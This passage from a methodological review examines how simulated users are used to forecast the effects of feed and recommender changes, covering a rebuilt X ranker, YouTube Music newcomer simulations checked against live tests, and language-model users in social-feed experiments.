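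The model therefore leaves out most features of the earlier simulations. Posts don't compete for a limited number of places. A retweet brings no new viewers, so nothing spreads from one user to another. Cascade size is exposure multiplied by the chance of a reaction, plus noise, so the results for cascade size largely follow from those for exposure. Exposure has no random element, so all 100 runs of a given rule gave the same exposure figure.

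The simulation also rests on the assumption that doubling a post's score relative to the median doubles its exposure. Narayanan warned against this kind of reasoning in 2023, when Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He wrote that the posts' reach might have grown by less or more than that, because reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other.

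Li and Gao found that the top 10% of posts were the same with and without the gate, and they offer this as evidence that a platform would lose no engagement by using it. But on X the top tenth of labelled posts received 98.1% of impressions. If the gate mainly reorders posts that few people would have seen, it may change little of what users see. It could have more effect on a personalised feed, where a post that ranks in the middle overall may be near the top for some users.

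The rebuilt ranker probably also predicts whether a post gets any reply from anyone, while X's model predicts whether a particular user will reply. The rebuilt ranker gives the matched posts a 24% to 28% chance of a reply on average, but posts in the corpus averaged 3.81 replies for 2,108 impressions, or about one reply for every 550 views. This difference could make likes look less important than they are. Likes and retweets supply 12% to 14% of the score in the rebuilt version, but about 35% when the weights are applied to reactions per view in the corpus. So likes may make up for missing replies more often on X than in the simulation.

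Twitter described its ranker as continuously trained, but the rebuilt one never learns from how users react to the posts it chooses, so Li and Gao describe their estimates as the immediate effect of a change. Users and authors don't adapt in the simulation either, though a gate that rewarded replies would give authors a reason to provoke them. The researchers argue that replies are harder to fake than likes, but language models have made faking them much easier.

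The 2023 formula may not have been the one in use when people wrote these posts. Bekavac and Mayer note that X made no substantial updates to the repository between July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The rebuild also leaves out parts of the published system, including the weight on replies that the post's author responds to, which counted 150 times as much as a like.

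### The charge of circularity

Li and Gao acknowledge that the result might follow from the design of the rule. A rule that requires replies and quotes will hold back posts that get few of them, and they had already found that low-credibility posts get fewer. They respond to this objection with three checks.

In the first check, they show that the gate moves a post down further when more of its score comes from likes and retweets, and that this holds within each credibility group. Low-credibility posts make up 61% of the quarter of posts that fall furthest and 44% of the quarter that fall least. This shows that the gate doesn't simply penalise particular sources, but it doesn't answer the objection that the formula guarantees such a pattern. In the second check, the gap in cascade size also narrows, but cascade size follows from exposure in this simulator.

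The third check failed. An AI model rated the claims in 400 labelled posts without information on the credibility of their sources. The gate moved posts with misleading claims down slightly less than the others. Li and Gao then used Community Notes, X's user-written fact-checks, and found 851 posts with notes, 805 of them rated misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again move them down slightly less. The researchers accept the result and say they don't present the gate as a detector of misinformation.

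Li and Gao did get the gate to act on misleading claims by adding a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts. At full strength, the classifier cancelled out the gate's effect on posts that rely on quick reactions, because the posts it flagged tended to rely on them less. At a much lower strength, misleading posts fell further than others, and the posts that relied most on quick reactions still fell 97% as far as they did without the classifier. Li and Gao call this a proof of concept and estimate that a proper test would need a few thousand rated posts.

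## YouTube Music's simulated newcomers checked against live tests

Li and Gao could compare their model with X only under the feed X was already running. A harder check is to forecast the effects of a new policy, then introduce it and compare the results. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) did this at Google in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, using simulated new users of YouTube Music. The task was choosing which artists to show people who had just joined. These users don't follow each other or share anything, so the study tests the method of simulating users, not a model of a social feed.

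A new user of YouTube Music sees a scrolling screen of artists and taps the ones she likes. The policy chooses more artists to show her based on what she has tapped and skipped, until she presses "Done." The app then uses her selections for its first recommendations. Each person does this only once, so a bad policy in a live test can give new users a poor first impression.

### Stable tastes and a changing session

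Each simulated user has two parts, and Hsu and colleagues trained both on logs of real users.

The first part generates tastes. New users have no listening history, so the researchers listed the artists that earlier users had each listened to most in their first weeks. They treated each list as that user's real taste at sign-up. They then trained a neural network to produce similar lists for invented people, one artist at a time, given a location and a device type.

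The logs support this use of later listening. The more an artist resembled those people later played, the more likely they were to have selected it. But their selections also shaped their first recommendations, which influenced some of what they played. Hsu and colleagues expect this influence to fade over the weeks as people search and explore. If it doesn't fade completely, the tastes treated as fixed are partly a product of the old policy.

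The second part is a session model, which decides whether the user selects each artist and whether she carries on. Write C for her tastes, location and device, q_t for the artist she sees at turn t, and S_t for everything that has happened in the session so far. Then

P(select) = f(C, q_t, S_t)

P(continue) = g(C, q_t, S_t)

C and the functions f and g are the same under every policy. S_t changes at every turn because it records the artists the simulated newcomer has seen, her responses, and how many artists she has selected. Nobody programs in boredom or satisfaction, but the network can learn their effects if they help predict what people do.

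This is looser than the fixed-preference assumption in most feed simulations, where a given post always has the same chance of a like. Here a user might select an artist who appears third but skip the same artist if they appear eightieth, after many similar ones. The policy can therefore affect her responses through what it has already shown her, but it can't change her tastes. Assuming fixed tastes seems reasonable for a single session, but it would be a much bigger assumption for months on a social feed.

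The model also simplifies how people use the screen by assuming that they look at artists one by one and never scroll back or undo a selection. These assumptions are less realistic on a desktop computer, which shows more artists at once, so the researchers simulated only mobile users.

### Running on the real system

Hsu and colleagues had their simulated users interact with YouTube Music's production system. For each user, the simulator opened a test account, requested artists as the app would, and sent back the user's selections. A separate data store kept these selections from affecting what real people saw. Because the policy under test was the real one, not a rebuilt ranker like Li and Gao's, any error in the forecast should come mainly from the simulated users.

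### Forecasting a new policy

The researchers first checked whether simulated users behaved like real ones under the policy that had produced the training logs. The simulation reproduced the distribution of session lengths well and that of selections fairly well. They then tried a new policy that favoured artists the user seemed most likely to select. The user model had not been trained on any data from this policy. The test covered one location and one type of device. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

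| | Users | Change in selections | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live test | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures the simulation came closer to the launch figure than the live test did. For selections, however, all three intervals include zero, so even half a million real users were not enough to establish that selections had changed. The simulation missed the launch figure by 0.19 points, but the intervals imply a standard error of about 1 point for that difference. Its true error could therefore be as large as 2 points, which is more than the effect it was meant to forecast. The live test missed by 1.9 points, which is also less than one standard error for that difference.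 The live test was too small to be informative, so its miss doesn't show that simulation is more accurate.

The number of artists shown is better evidence. The simulation and the launch data both show a fall of about 1%, and neither interval includes zero, so a prediction of no change would have been wrong. However, the launch figure compares users before and after the change instead of randomly assigned groups, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected it.

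Hsu and colleagues also checked how well the model predicted individual selections. Its accuracy score was 0.760 on logs from after the launch, almost the same as the 0.763 on its training data. So the model didn't get noticeably worse at predicting selections when the policy changed.

The simulation's interval is narrow partly because it is easy to simulate many users. The researchers point out that adding more users reduces only random noise. If the model overestimates people's patience, a billion simulated users will produce a precise but wrong estimate, and the interval in the table doesn't account for that error.

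### Using the simulation to choose a setting

Next, the team tried three new versions of the model that predicts selections on simulated users, to choose which to test live. The best version in simulation was forecast to raise the share of artists selected by 1.15% (−1.71 to +4.01). In a live test it raised the share by 2.06% (0.20 to 3.92), and YouTube Music launched it. The researchers report no live results for the other two versions, so either might have done better.

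A later policy gave each artist the score

predicted chance of selection + λ × coverage

where coverage is how much the artist adds to the range of music the user has been asked about. A high λ spreads the artists across more kinds of music. YouTube Music was already using λ = 0.1, and the team simulated nine other values. They took three of these to a live test: 0.2 and 0.05, which had the largest forecast gains in selections, and 0.001, for which the forecast was almost no change. They ran one large test, then split its data by time into three parts to imitate smaller tests.

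| Change in selections | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | +0.07 ± 3.42% | +0.84 ± 3.16% | +2.35 ± 3.32% | 0.2, 0.05, 0.001 |
| Large live test | −0.12 ± 1.88% | +0.75 ± 1.22% | +0.79 ± 1.98% | 0.2, 0.05, 0.001 |
| Small test 1 | +0.71 ± 3.35% | +1.60 ± 1.91% | +1.17 ± 3.81% | 0.05, 0.2, 0.001 |
| Small test 2 | +1.62 ± 3.40% | +0.54 ± 2.96% | +0.52 ± 3.38% | 0.001, 0.05, 0.2 |
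| Small test 3 | −2.11 ± 2.50% | +0.07 ± 3.02% | +0.61 ± 3.36% | 0.2, 0.05, 0.001 |

The simulation put the three settings in the same order as the large test, and only one of the three small tests did. This is only suggestive, because a random guess would match one of the six possible orders one time in six, and the order in the large test is itself uncertain. In that test, 0.2 beat 0.05 by just 0.04 points, and every interval in the table includes zero, so a repeat could easily reverse the two. If they count as tied, the simulation and the large test agree only that 0.001 came last, as it did in two of the three small tests.

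Hsu and colleagues note that the comparison favours the small tests in one way. Each is a third of the large test, so it should resemble the large test more than an independent experiment would.

The forecast for 0.2 was about three times the gain in the large test. The difference is well within the noise, but some overestimation is expected because the highest of nine noisy forecasts is probably high partly by chance.

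Results for the number of artists shown are less encouraging. Hsu and colleagues report that neither the simulation nor any small test matched the large test's ranking of the settings. However, their printed ranking for the large test doesn't fit their own figures, in which 0.2 had the largest increase (0.30%) and the other two settings tied at −0.29%. The 0.2 setting also ranked first in two of the small tests, while 0.001 ranked first in the simulation.

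### Two conditions for success

A user model is counterfactually robust if its predictions hold for policies that its training data don't include. Hsu and colleagues expect this when two conditions are met. The training data must be reasonably varied, either because the company has run several policies or because users behave in varied ways, and the new policy must not be radically different from the old ones. They say their own set-up met both conditions.

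This is because the model can learn f and g only from situations that occurred. Suppose the old policy never showed metal bands to someone who had just selected three jazz musicians. The logs would contain no jazz fan's response to metal, so the model's prediction of that response would be a guess. A new policy that slightly reorders the artists will seldom depend on such guesses, but one that mixes genres at random will depend on them constantly.

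This is a problem for applying the method to social feeds. Small changes stay close to what the logs recorded, but their effects are also small, and even hundreds of thousands of real users may not be enough to check the forecast. Replacing an engagement-ranked feed with a newest-first one changes much more of what people see, so the effects are easy to measure, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. But the old logs are least useful for predicting the effects of such a large change. The YouTube Music results therefore offer the least support for the comparisons that feed simulations make most often.

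Hsu and colleagues suggest using the distance between the new policy and the old ones as a warning sign, though they leave open how to measure it. They also point out that live tests reveal when the simulation has overrated a policy, but not when it has underrated one, because the company drops that policy without testing it. They therefore recommend sometimes running live tests of policies that did badly in simulation.

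### Meta's bots on Facebook's own code

Facebook, now Meta, was already simulating users in a social network. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called WW, in which bots send one another messages and friend requests through the same production code that serves real users, while staying isolated from those users.

In a 2020 announcement, Facebook called simulations of this type "highly realistic". Ahlgren and colleagues are more specific, distinguishing "platform realism" (the simulation uses the real platform) from "end user realism" (the bots act like people). WW always has platform realism, but many of its uses don't need end user realism. To catch certain faults in Messenger, for example, bots only had to keep messaging each other, because a fault would reduce the number of messages. Other bots learned to behave like scammers so that engineers could look for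 changes that would make scamming harder.

A comparison of feeds, by contrast, depends above all on whether simulated users respond to posts as people would. Ahlgren and colleagues say that predicting the real world from the simulation and working out what causes what are still open problems. They don't report checking any forecast of a feed change against a live test. A 2021 paper on the same system, *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, still describes validating the system's results as a research challenge.

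### Later checks in shopping and marketing

In 2025 and 2026, several companies compared results from simulated users with live tests, mostly using language models to play the users. The tests involved shopping, marketing and food, not social feeds.

*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closest to a feed comparison. The team ran eight simulators on two ways of ranking products in a shopping feed, with 5,000 users per ranking in each simulator, and compared the results with a live test of the same two rankings. The team's own simulator, trained on real shopping sessions, reproduced 71% of the real difference in click rates. Four other trained simulators reproduced between 2% and 30%. Two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated the difference, at 158% and 215% of its real size. Zhao and colleagues give no intervals, and a single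 live test can't show whether the same simulator would win again.

In tests on repeated visits, one of the simulators that fell short matched shoppers' actual click rate more closely than the winner did, and it was almost as good as the winner at reproducing differences between groups of shoppers. Yet it captured only 30% of the effect of changing the ranking. A simulator can therefore accurately reproduce how people behave under one policy and still mispredict how much they will respond to another.

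In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used a language model to simulate 67 past marketing tests at Amazon, with 1,000 simulated customers in each, and largely failed to reproduce the results. The average error was several times the size of a typical real effect. The simulation got the direction right in 70% of tests, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. The real results were so noisy that an exact repeat of each live test would have agreed with the original only about 69% of the time. When they sorted the tests into launch, don't launch and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real result in 41% of cases, against 33% by chance.

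They then adjusted the simulation using customers' behaviour from before each test. In the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error fell about 77-fold. Since the real effects were small, much of that improvement may have come from shrinking the forecasts towards zero.

Another Amazon team got better results on easier tests. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026) first dropped the tests with unclear outcomes, which left 20 of more than 50 click-rate tests and 20 of about 40 subscription tests. They predicted the direction correctly in 75% of the remaining click-rate tests and 80% of the remaining subscription tests. Accuracy depended heavily on the question format. It was 75% to 80% when they showed the language model both designs and had it rate each from 1 to 10, but only 40% when they showed it one design at a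 time and had it choose yes or no. They compared these formats on the same 40 tests, so the best one may do less well on new tests.

Language models can also understate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, a study from Spotify, Persson (2026) used headline tests from the website Upworthy and found that a language model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Adjusting the answers to human data closed the gap. In *AgentA/B* (2025), a change to a shopping site's filters had an effect in the same direction on 1,000 simulated shoppers as in a live test on 2 million people, but one such match is weak evidence.

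Ranking options correctly is easier than predicting the size of an effect. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 55 past tests of recommenders on a food platform. Its simulator was better than the rival simulators tested at ranking the options by the number of pages people visited. In the shopping test by Zhao and colleagues, a version of the same simulator reproduced just 2% of the real effect. That version used a smaller language model and was tested on a different platform, so the results don't contradict each other, but success on one platform didn't carry over to the other. Bougie and colleagues warn that the simulator may need additions such as longer memory to handle social media feeds.

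### Working without a company's logs

Hsu and colleagues needed logs from an earlier sign-up screen, records of weeks of later listening, and access to the production system. Academics usually have none of these. Without logs, they have to choose how simulated users behave, as Bartley and colleagues did when they set the probabilities of a like, and any forecast for a real platform then depends on those choices.

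Public data can fill part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues have released 64,729 shopping sessions by 11,010 people for non-commercial research, including what was on the screen at each step. That is enough to train a session model, although how people shop may be a poor guide to how they react to political posts. Benomar and colleagues found that simulated users built from public shopping records did about as well as those built from company data. They were right in 70% of the click tests and 90% of the subscription tests, or one fewer click test and two more subscription tests out of 20 of each. Users built from film reviews were right in 65% and 60%. This hints that the data should come from a similar activity, but there were too few tests to be confident.

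Researchers can also ask people to donate their records, as Vombatkere and colleagues did with TikTok viewing histories. These records show how people reacted to the feed they had, but not how they would react to a different one. A team that recruits its own participants can measure this by randomly assigning them to different feeds. The team could then train a user model on one group, predict how the other group would behave, and compare the prediction with what that group did.

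## Language-model users checked against a field experiment

Large language models can also simulate users without a company's logs. The researcher gives the model a short description of a person and a list of posts, and the model generates that person's actions. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 15,000 users this way, showed them five versions of a feed, and compared part of the results with an experiment on real people.

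### A fixed profile is not a fixed preference

In their Twitter simulation, Bartley and colleagues set the probabilities of a like by hand. Nobody sets such numbers for a language-model user. The behaviour rule is instead

P(action) = M(profile, instructions, feed, memory)

where M is the language model. The profile stays the same throughout the run and under every feed policy. But the chance that a user likes a given post can also depend on the posts around it, its place in the list, and what she did earlier. Rewording the instructions or switching to another model changes M itself. The researcher therefore fixes the description of a person, while her preferences are implicit in the model and can shift.

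In the YouTube Music simulation, earlier events in a session also affected a user's choices, but Hsu and colleagues had trained that rule on real sessions. A general-purpose language model is not, by default, fitted to the behavior of the platform's users.

Language-model users can respond to what a post says, whereas Bartley and colleagues' rule gives a joke and a death notice by the same author the same chance of a like. They can also write replies. Researchers can therefore study changes to a post's wording or the tone of a conversation, and they don't have to invent a probability for every kind of post.

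### From three feeds to six interventions

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of feeds done this way. Its 500 users were modelled on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of voters. GPT-3.5 played each user for roughly one simulated day in July 2020, sharing news stories, liking posts and writing comments.

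One feed showed a user the most popular posts from the 30 accounts she followed, which tended to share her politics. Another showed the most popular posts from everyone. A third, "bridging" feed ranked each post by how many likes it got from members of the party opposed to the author's. The percentages below are derived from an index in the paper.

| Feed | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines | Toxicity score |
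|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| Everyone | 15% | 11% | 0.13 |
| Bridging | 66.5% | 41% | 0.07 |

The bridging feed has a high share of cross-party likes partly because it promotes posts that get them. The comments and their tone are more informative, and a model with only like probabilities could not have produced them. However, an automated tool scored the toxicity, and Törnberg and colleagues warn that developers train language models to be more polite than real social media users. Toxicity in the second feed was still close to the average for American tweets.

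Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, also let 500 simulated users choose whom to follow, and tested six changes to the platform, running each five times. In the baseline, half of a ten-post feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half were widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Sorting the second half newest-first reduced inequality the most, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. But it also strengthened the tendency of more partisan users to attract more attention.

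Promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning weakened that tendency but concentrated attention slightly more. It also raised the share of follows that crossed party lines from about 8% to 13%, though one of the five baseline runs also reached 13%. Demoting popular posts reduced inequality somewhat. Boosting posts from the other party, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies had little effect.

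Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. This is convincing for political segregation, which newest-first sorting did not reduce, but less so for inequality. The baseline feed already gave half its places to popular posts, and inequality fell sharply when they stopped favoring those posts.

Real users have since tried feeds of this type. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Tucker, Willer and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared five alternative ranking algorithms with a control group and concluded that bridging content can improve some social outcomes without necessarily reducing engagement. They also recorded more reports of negative experiences, and found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other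 side. The two simulations measured follow links, reactions and tone instead, so this experiment can't be used to check their numbers.

### Five versions of a news feed

Li and colleagues asked how a platform could get people to engage more with reliable news. They simulated users with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in OASIS, a framework for running large numbers of language-model users. Each user's profile contained a name, username, age, gender and level of education.

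The posts were 467,312 real tweets, including 32,039 from 35 news outlets rated reliable, such as Reuters. At each of 20 steps, a user received 40 posts, drawn at random but with about 10% on politics. The model processed all 40 posts at once, along with a record of the user's last five steps, and chose which posts to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow.

Simulated users did not write posts and could not affect one another, and following an account did not change what they saw later. The study therefore measures only how individuals react to a feed and cannot capture effects that spread through a network.

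The control group saw the feed unchanged. One group had two news posts swapped in at random places, and another had four. A further group saw the two added posts under the name of a celebrity, such as Rihanna or LeBron James, instead of the news outlet's. In the last group, the two posts appeared in the first and third places. The reaction figures below are estimates adjusted for age, gender and education.

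| Condition | News posts per feed | News reactions per step | News as a share of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.52 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two posts added | 2.49 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four posts added | 4.46 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Celebrity source | 2.49 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Moved to the top | 2.49 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Some increase was almost inevitable, because more than half of the control feeds contained no news to react to. The comparisons with the two-post group are more useful. Adding four posts instead of two raised the number of reactions by 60%, while moving the same two posts to the top multiplied the number of reactions by seven.

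The celebrity result may be partly due to the prompt. Users read in it that they might see posts from famous celebrities marked as verified, which could have drawn their attention to those posts. The gain also came mainly from reposts and follows, with hardly any increase in likes. A user who follows the account shown on such a post is presumably following the celebrity, so the follow is weak evidence of interest in news.

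### The comparison with YouTube users

The human benchmark comes from *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), who recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for four weeks. During the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos in the background of some participants' browsers every ten minutes. YouTube's recommender counted these videos as part of the person's viewing history and began to suggest more news.

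The analysis covered 1,188 people. Those with the altered history watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group, and the share of news in their viewing was 16 percentage points higher. In the week after the treatment ended, they still watched 0.25 more news videos per day.

Li and colleagues compared this with the groups that had two or four posts added. One study's outcome was videos watched on YouTube and the other's was reactions to posts from X, so the researchers compared how much each treatment raised news's share of activity. They divided this increase by the "dose", the rise in news's share of what people were shown, and called the result dose-normalised efficiency.

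| | YouTube users | Two posts added | Four posts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in news's share of the feed (points) | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Rise in news's share of activity (points) | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Efficiency | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

An efficiency of 1.36 means that each extra percentage point of news in the recommendations came with 1.36 extra percentage points of news in what people watched. The effects are in the same direction, and the two-post group's efficiency is very close to the human figure. The four-post group's efficiency is further from that figure, even though its dose was closer to the one on YouTube.

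### Why the match is weak evidence

If simulated users had no preferences and reacted to posts at random, like those in YSocial, news would make up the same share of their reactions as of their feeds. Any rise in one share would equal the rise in the other, so the efficiency would be exactly 1. This is closer to the four-post group's 1.11 than the human figure is. Because random users would nearly pass this test, it can't show that the language model has captured how people respond to news.

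The human efficiency also depends on how the dose is calculated. Yu and colleagues reported that news made up 16.42% of recommendations in the treated group and 7.69% in the control group, a dose of 8.73 percentage points. Li and colleagues recalculated the dose as 11.99 points so that they could average recommendations over each person in the same way as viewing. This is sensible, but with the published dose the human efficiency would be 1.87, and neither simulated group would be close to it.

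A separate analysis in the YouTube study found that when news's share of recommendations rose by 1 point on one day, its share of viewing rose by only 0.16 points the next day. This is a short-term response, while the much higher figure of 1.36 comes from comparing whole groups over two weeks. During those weeks, watching news could lead to more news recommendations, so news's share of recommendations was partly a result of what people watched.

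The YouTube data also suggest that more changed than the amount of news. People in the control group watched less news than YouTube recommended (3.59% of viewing against 7.69% of recommendations), while treated people watched slightly more (18.67% against 16.42%). If users had always found news less appealing than other videos, its share of viewing would have stayed below its share of recommendations in both groups. Perhaps YouTube found news that suited the treated people better, or one news video led to another. Moves from one news video straight to the next became about 1.5 times as common. The simulation adds news posts at random, so it can't reproduce a recommender learning which news a person likes.

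The same experiment offered a harder test. Yu and colleagues showed another group a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect on what that group watched. A language model might well react more to news after reading such a banner, so correctly predicting no effect would be more impressive than predicting an increase. Li and colleagues also recommend a stronger test, in which researchers publish the simulation's predictions before running the human experiment.

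### How a language model reads a feed

The study's largest effect, which came from moving news to the top of the feed, has not been checked against human data. In the control group, users reacted to 85% of ordinary posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in places 11 to 40. The first three places received 70% of all reactions.

A post's topic made little difference in first place, where ordinary posts averaged 0.99 reactions and news posts 0.94. The gain from moving news to the top therefore came almost entirely from position, even though the model can respond to content. Position must also account for much of the gain from adding posts at random places. With two added posts, at least one lands in the top three in only about one feed in seven, and most of the extra reactions probably came from those feeds.

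People also favour the top of a list, but the effect in experiments is much smaller. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular feed. Lower-ranked posts received about 40% less engagement. If that applied here, moving a post from a low place to the top would raise reactions by about two thirds, not sevenfold, though this is only a rough guide because the feeds differ. In *Nudges for news recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) found that prominent placement also led people to select and remember more environmental news. Li and colleagues' result is therefore plausible in direction but probably too large.

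The likely reason they give is that a person scrolls and may stop at any point, while a language model receives the whole feed as one long text, and language models often use some parts of a long text more than others. To separate the effect of a post's place on the screen from that of its place in the prompt, a researcher could label each post with its screen position and then list the posts in a random order. The model would be responding to rank if its reactions followed the labels, whereas reactions that followed the order of the text would come from how the model processes long text.

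Memory may also have contributed. News in first place averaged 1.15 reactions in the group that always saw it there, compared with 1.04 in the two-post group, where it came first by chance. This may be because users who had reacted to news in recent steps became more likely to do so again. If so, the feed policy changed their preferences within the run, even though their profiles never changed.

### The users who did nothing

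Li and colleagues dropped 1,165 simulated users who took no action in any of the 20 steps, leaving 13,835. The control group kept 2,447 users, while each of the other groups kept between 2,827 and 2,878. If each group began with about 3,000, the control group lost 18% of its users and the others lost 4% to 6%. Random assignment can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the conditions apparently affected whether users did anything.

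Dropping users for something that happened after random assignment means the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable. The bias is probably small and makes the study understate its effects, because counting the dropped users as zeros would lower the control group's average the most and make the effects slightly larger. Yu and colleagues also excluded inactive people, but they found no significant differences in early uninstallation or inactivity between the treated groups and the control group.

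### Does the profile or the model decide?

The profiles made little difference in the news study. Simulated users with doctorates reacted to news about 20% more often than those with some high school education, while even the weakest change to the feed increased reactions more than eightfold. This could mean that feeds matter much more than education, but it could also mean that a few words about a person barely affect GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues cite evidence from Bisbee and colleagues (2024) that language models' answers may vary less than people's.

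*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* describes 214 small social networks in which different language models took turns playing the same characters, to separate the model's influence from the character's. The characters came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. With two models in a network, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments received per post, and the character explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The same character received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did.

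These figures measure the attention users attracted, not what they chose to react to, and the networks with more models were also larger. But they show that a character's description doesn't fully determine how the character behaves. From word choice alone, a classifier could identify the model 92% of the time and the character 33% of the time. The 33% rate is still about 14 times the rate expected from guessing, so the descriptions had some influence.

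User profiles may have more effect when they describe personality. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100 users each across six language models, varying how open, agreeable or anxious the users were. Groups with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but split less into separate camps. Greater openness increased polarization among disagreeable users and reduced it among agreeable ones, a pattern that appeared in more than one family of models.

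But one of the study's other measures did not replicate across models. Using a topic on which the users had no reason to divide, Bin Tareaf traced the failure to differences in how the models answer questions. The paper also cites evidence that a language model's measured personality shifts with the wording and order of questions and with the conversation before them. A profile that produces the right answers on a questionnaire may therefore stop working after many steps in a feed.

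### A benchmark called "real-world"

More detailed profiles can include a person's actual tastes. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built simulated users called A/B Agents from people's film ratings. A language model summarised each person's preferences, and the simulated user then browsed film posters and descriptions on a mock website, remembering earlier films. Each action added to its fatigue, but added less when it was more interested, and it left when its fatigue reached a limit. The researchers set these amounts by hand, so their choices still affected how the simulated user behaved.

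Zhang and colleagues tested five recommenders, from random suggestions to a neural network called DeepFM. The table lists three of them, with the share of displayed films that users clicked on.

| Recommender | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 9% | 29% |
| Most popular films | 31% | 19% | 45% |
| DeepFM | 45% | 29% | 54% |

All three language models ranked the recommenders in the same order, but click rates varied widely between models. Users played by Gemini clicked on random recommendations as often as users played by GPT-4o-mini clicked on DeepFM's recommendations.

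The paper compares these rankings with results labelled "Real-World", which measure how well each recommender predicted ratings that the researchers had held back from the same dataset. This is offline evaluation, not a live A/B test, so it can't show whether people would have clicked on films they never rated or how long they would have kept browsing. The offline measures also differ on the best recommender for films, with DeepFM first on one and AFN first on the other. The agreement between the simulated rankings and the offline results shows that the simulated users can tell a poor recommender from a good one, but offline evaluation could already do that without them.

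### Getting closer to fixed preferences

A researcher who wants language-model users with fixed preferences could collect their reactions before the simulation starts. She would freeze the model version and the prompt, show each user one post at a time with no memory, and repeat this often enough to estimate the probability of each reaction. The simulation would then use the same probabilities under every feed policy. A user's reaction would still depend on the words of a post, but not on the post's place in the prompt or the user's earlier actions.

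This would take many more calls to the model and would remove realistic effects, such as users losing interest after several similar posts. The probabilities would also still be the language model's guesses. The researcher could check them by showing real participants a sample of the same posts, one at a time, and comparing the probabilities with how often the participants react.

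## What happens when tastes, follow links or the recommender can change

On a real platform, people's tastes can shift, they can follow new accounts, and the recommender can retrain on what they do. Researchers have studied each of these changes in simulation, and field experiments give some idea of how much real people change.

### When users are drawn towards what they watch

In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) study a recommender that never shows harmful content, although its users can find it elsewhere. For example, a news feed might never link to a hoax site, but its readers can still search for one.

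At each step, the user either clicks one of the items on offer or goes off and picks something from everything that exists. How much she likes an item is its score:

s = e^(v·u)

Here v is a list of numbers describing the item, u is a matching list describing her tastes, and v·u is large when the two fit. If the items on offer have a total score of s_E, then

P(click) = s_E / (s_E + c)

where c sets how easily she wanders off. When she does, she picks from the whole catalogue in proportion to score. If harmful items hold a share h of the catalogue's total score,

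P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

Suppose the platform wants clicks but also wants to avoid harm, and gives harm a weight of λ. It then maximises

P(click) − λP(harm) = (1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

With fixed tastes, h is the same whatever the recommender shows. The only way to reduce harm is to get more clicks, so showing the top-scored items gets the most clicks and causes the least harm, however large λ is. This depends on the recommender never showing harmful items, since otherwise the most clickable item might be harmful.

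Chee and colleagues then let tastes move. After the user consumes an item v, her tastes become

u(t+1) = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u(t)

where α is the pull of the item and β is the pull back towards her original tastes, u₀. The researchers track the average of this over everything she might choose. Now h depends on what the recommender showed her earlier.

As a small example, suppose a single number describes a user's taste for violent films and starts at 0.1. The catalogue has a thriller (v = 1), a comedy (v = −1) and a harmful film (v = 2) that the recommender never shows. The recommender shows one film at a time, with c = 1 and α = β.

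| Film shown | Clicks, fixed taste | Harm, fixed taste | Clicks, after taste settles | Harm, after taste settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the thriller | 52% | 18% | 65% | 21% |
| Always the comedy | 48% | 20% | 52% | 14% |

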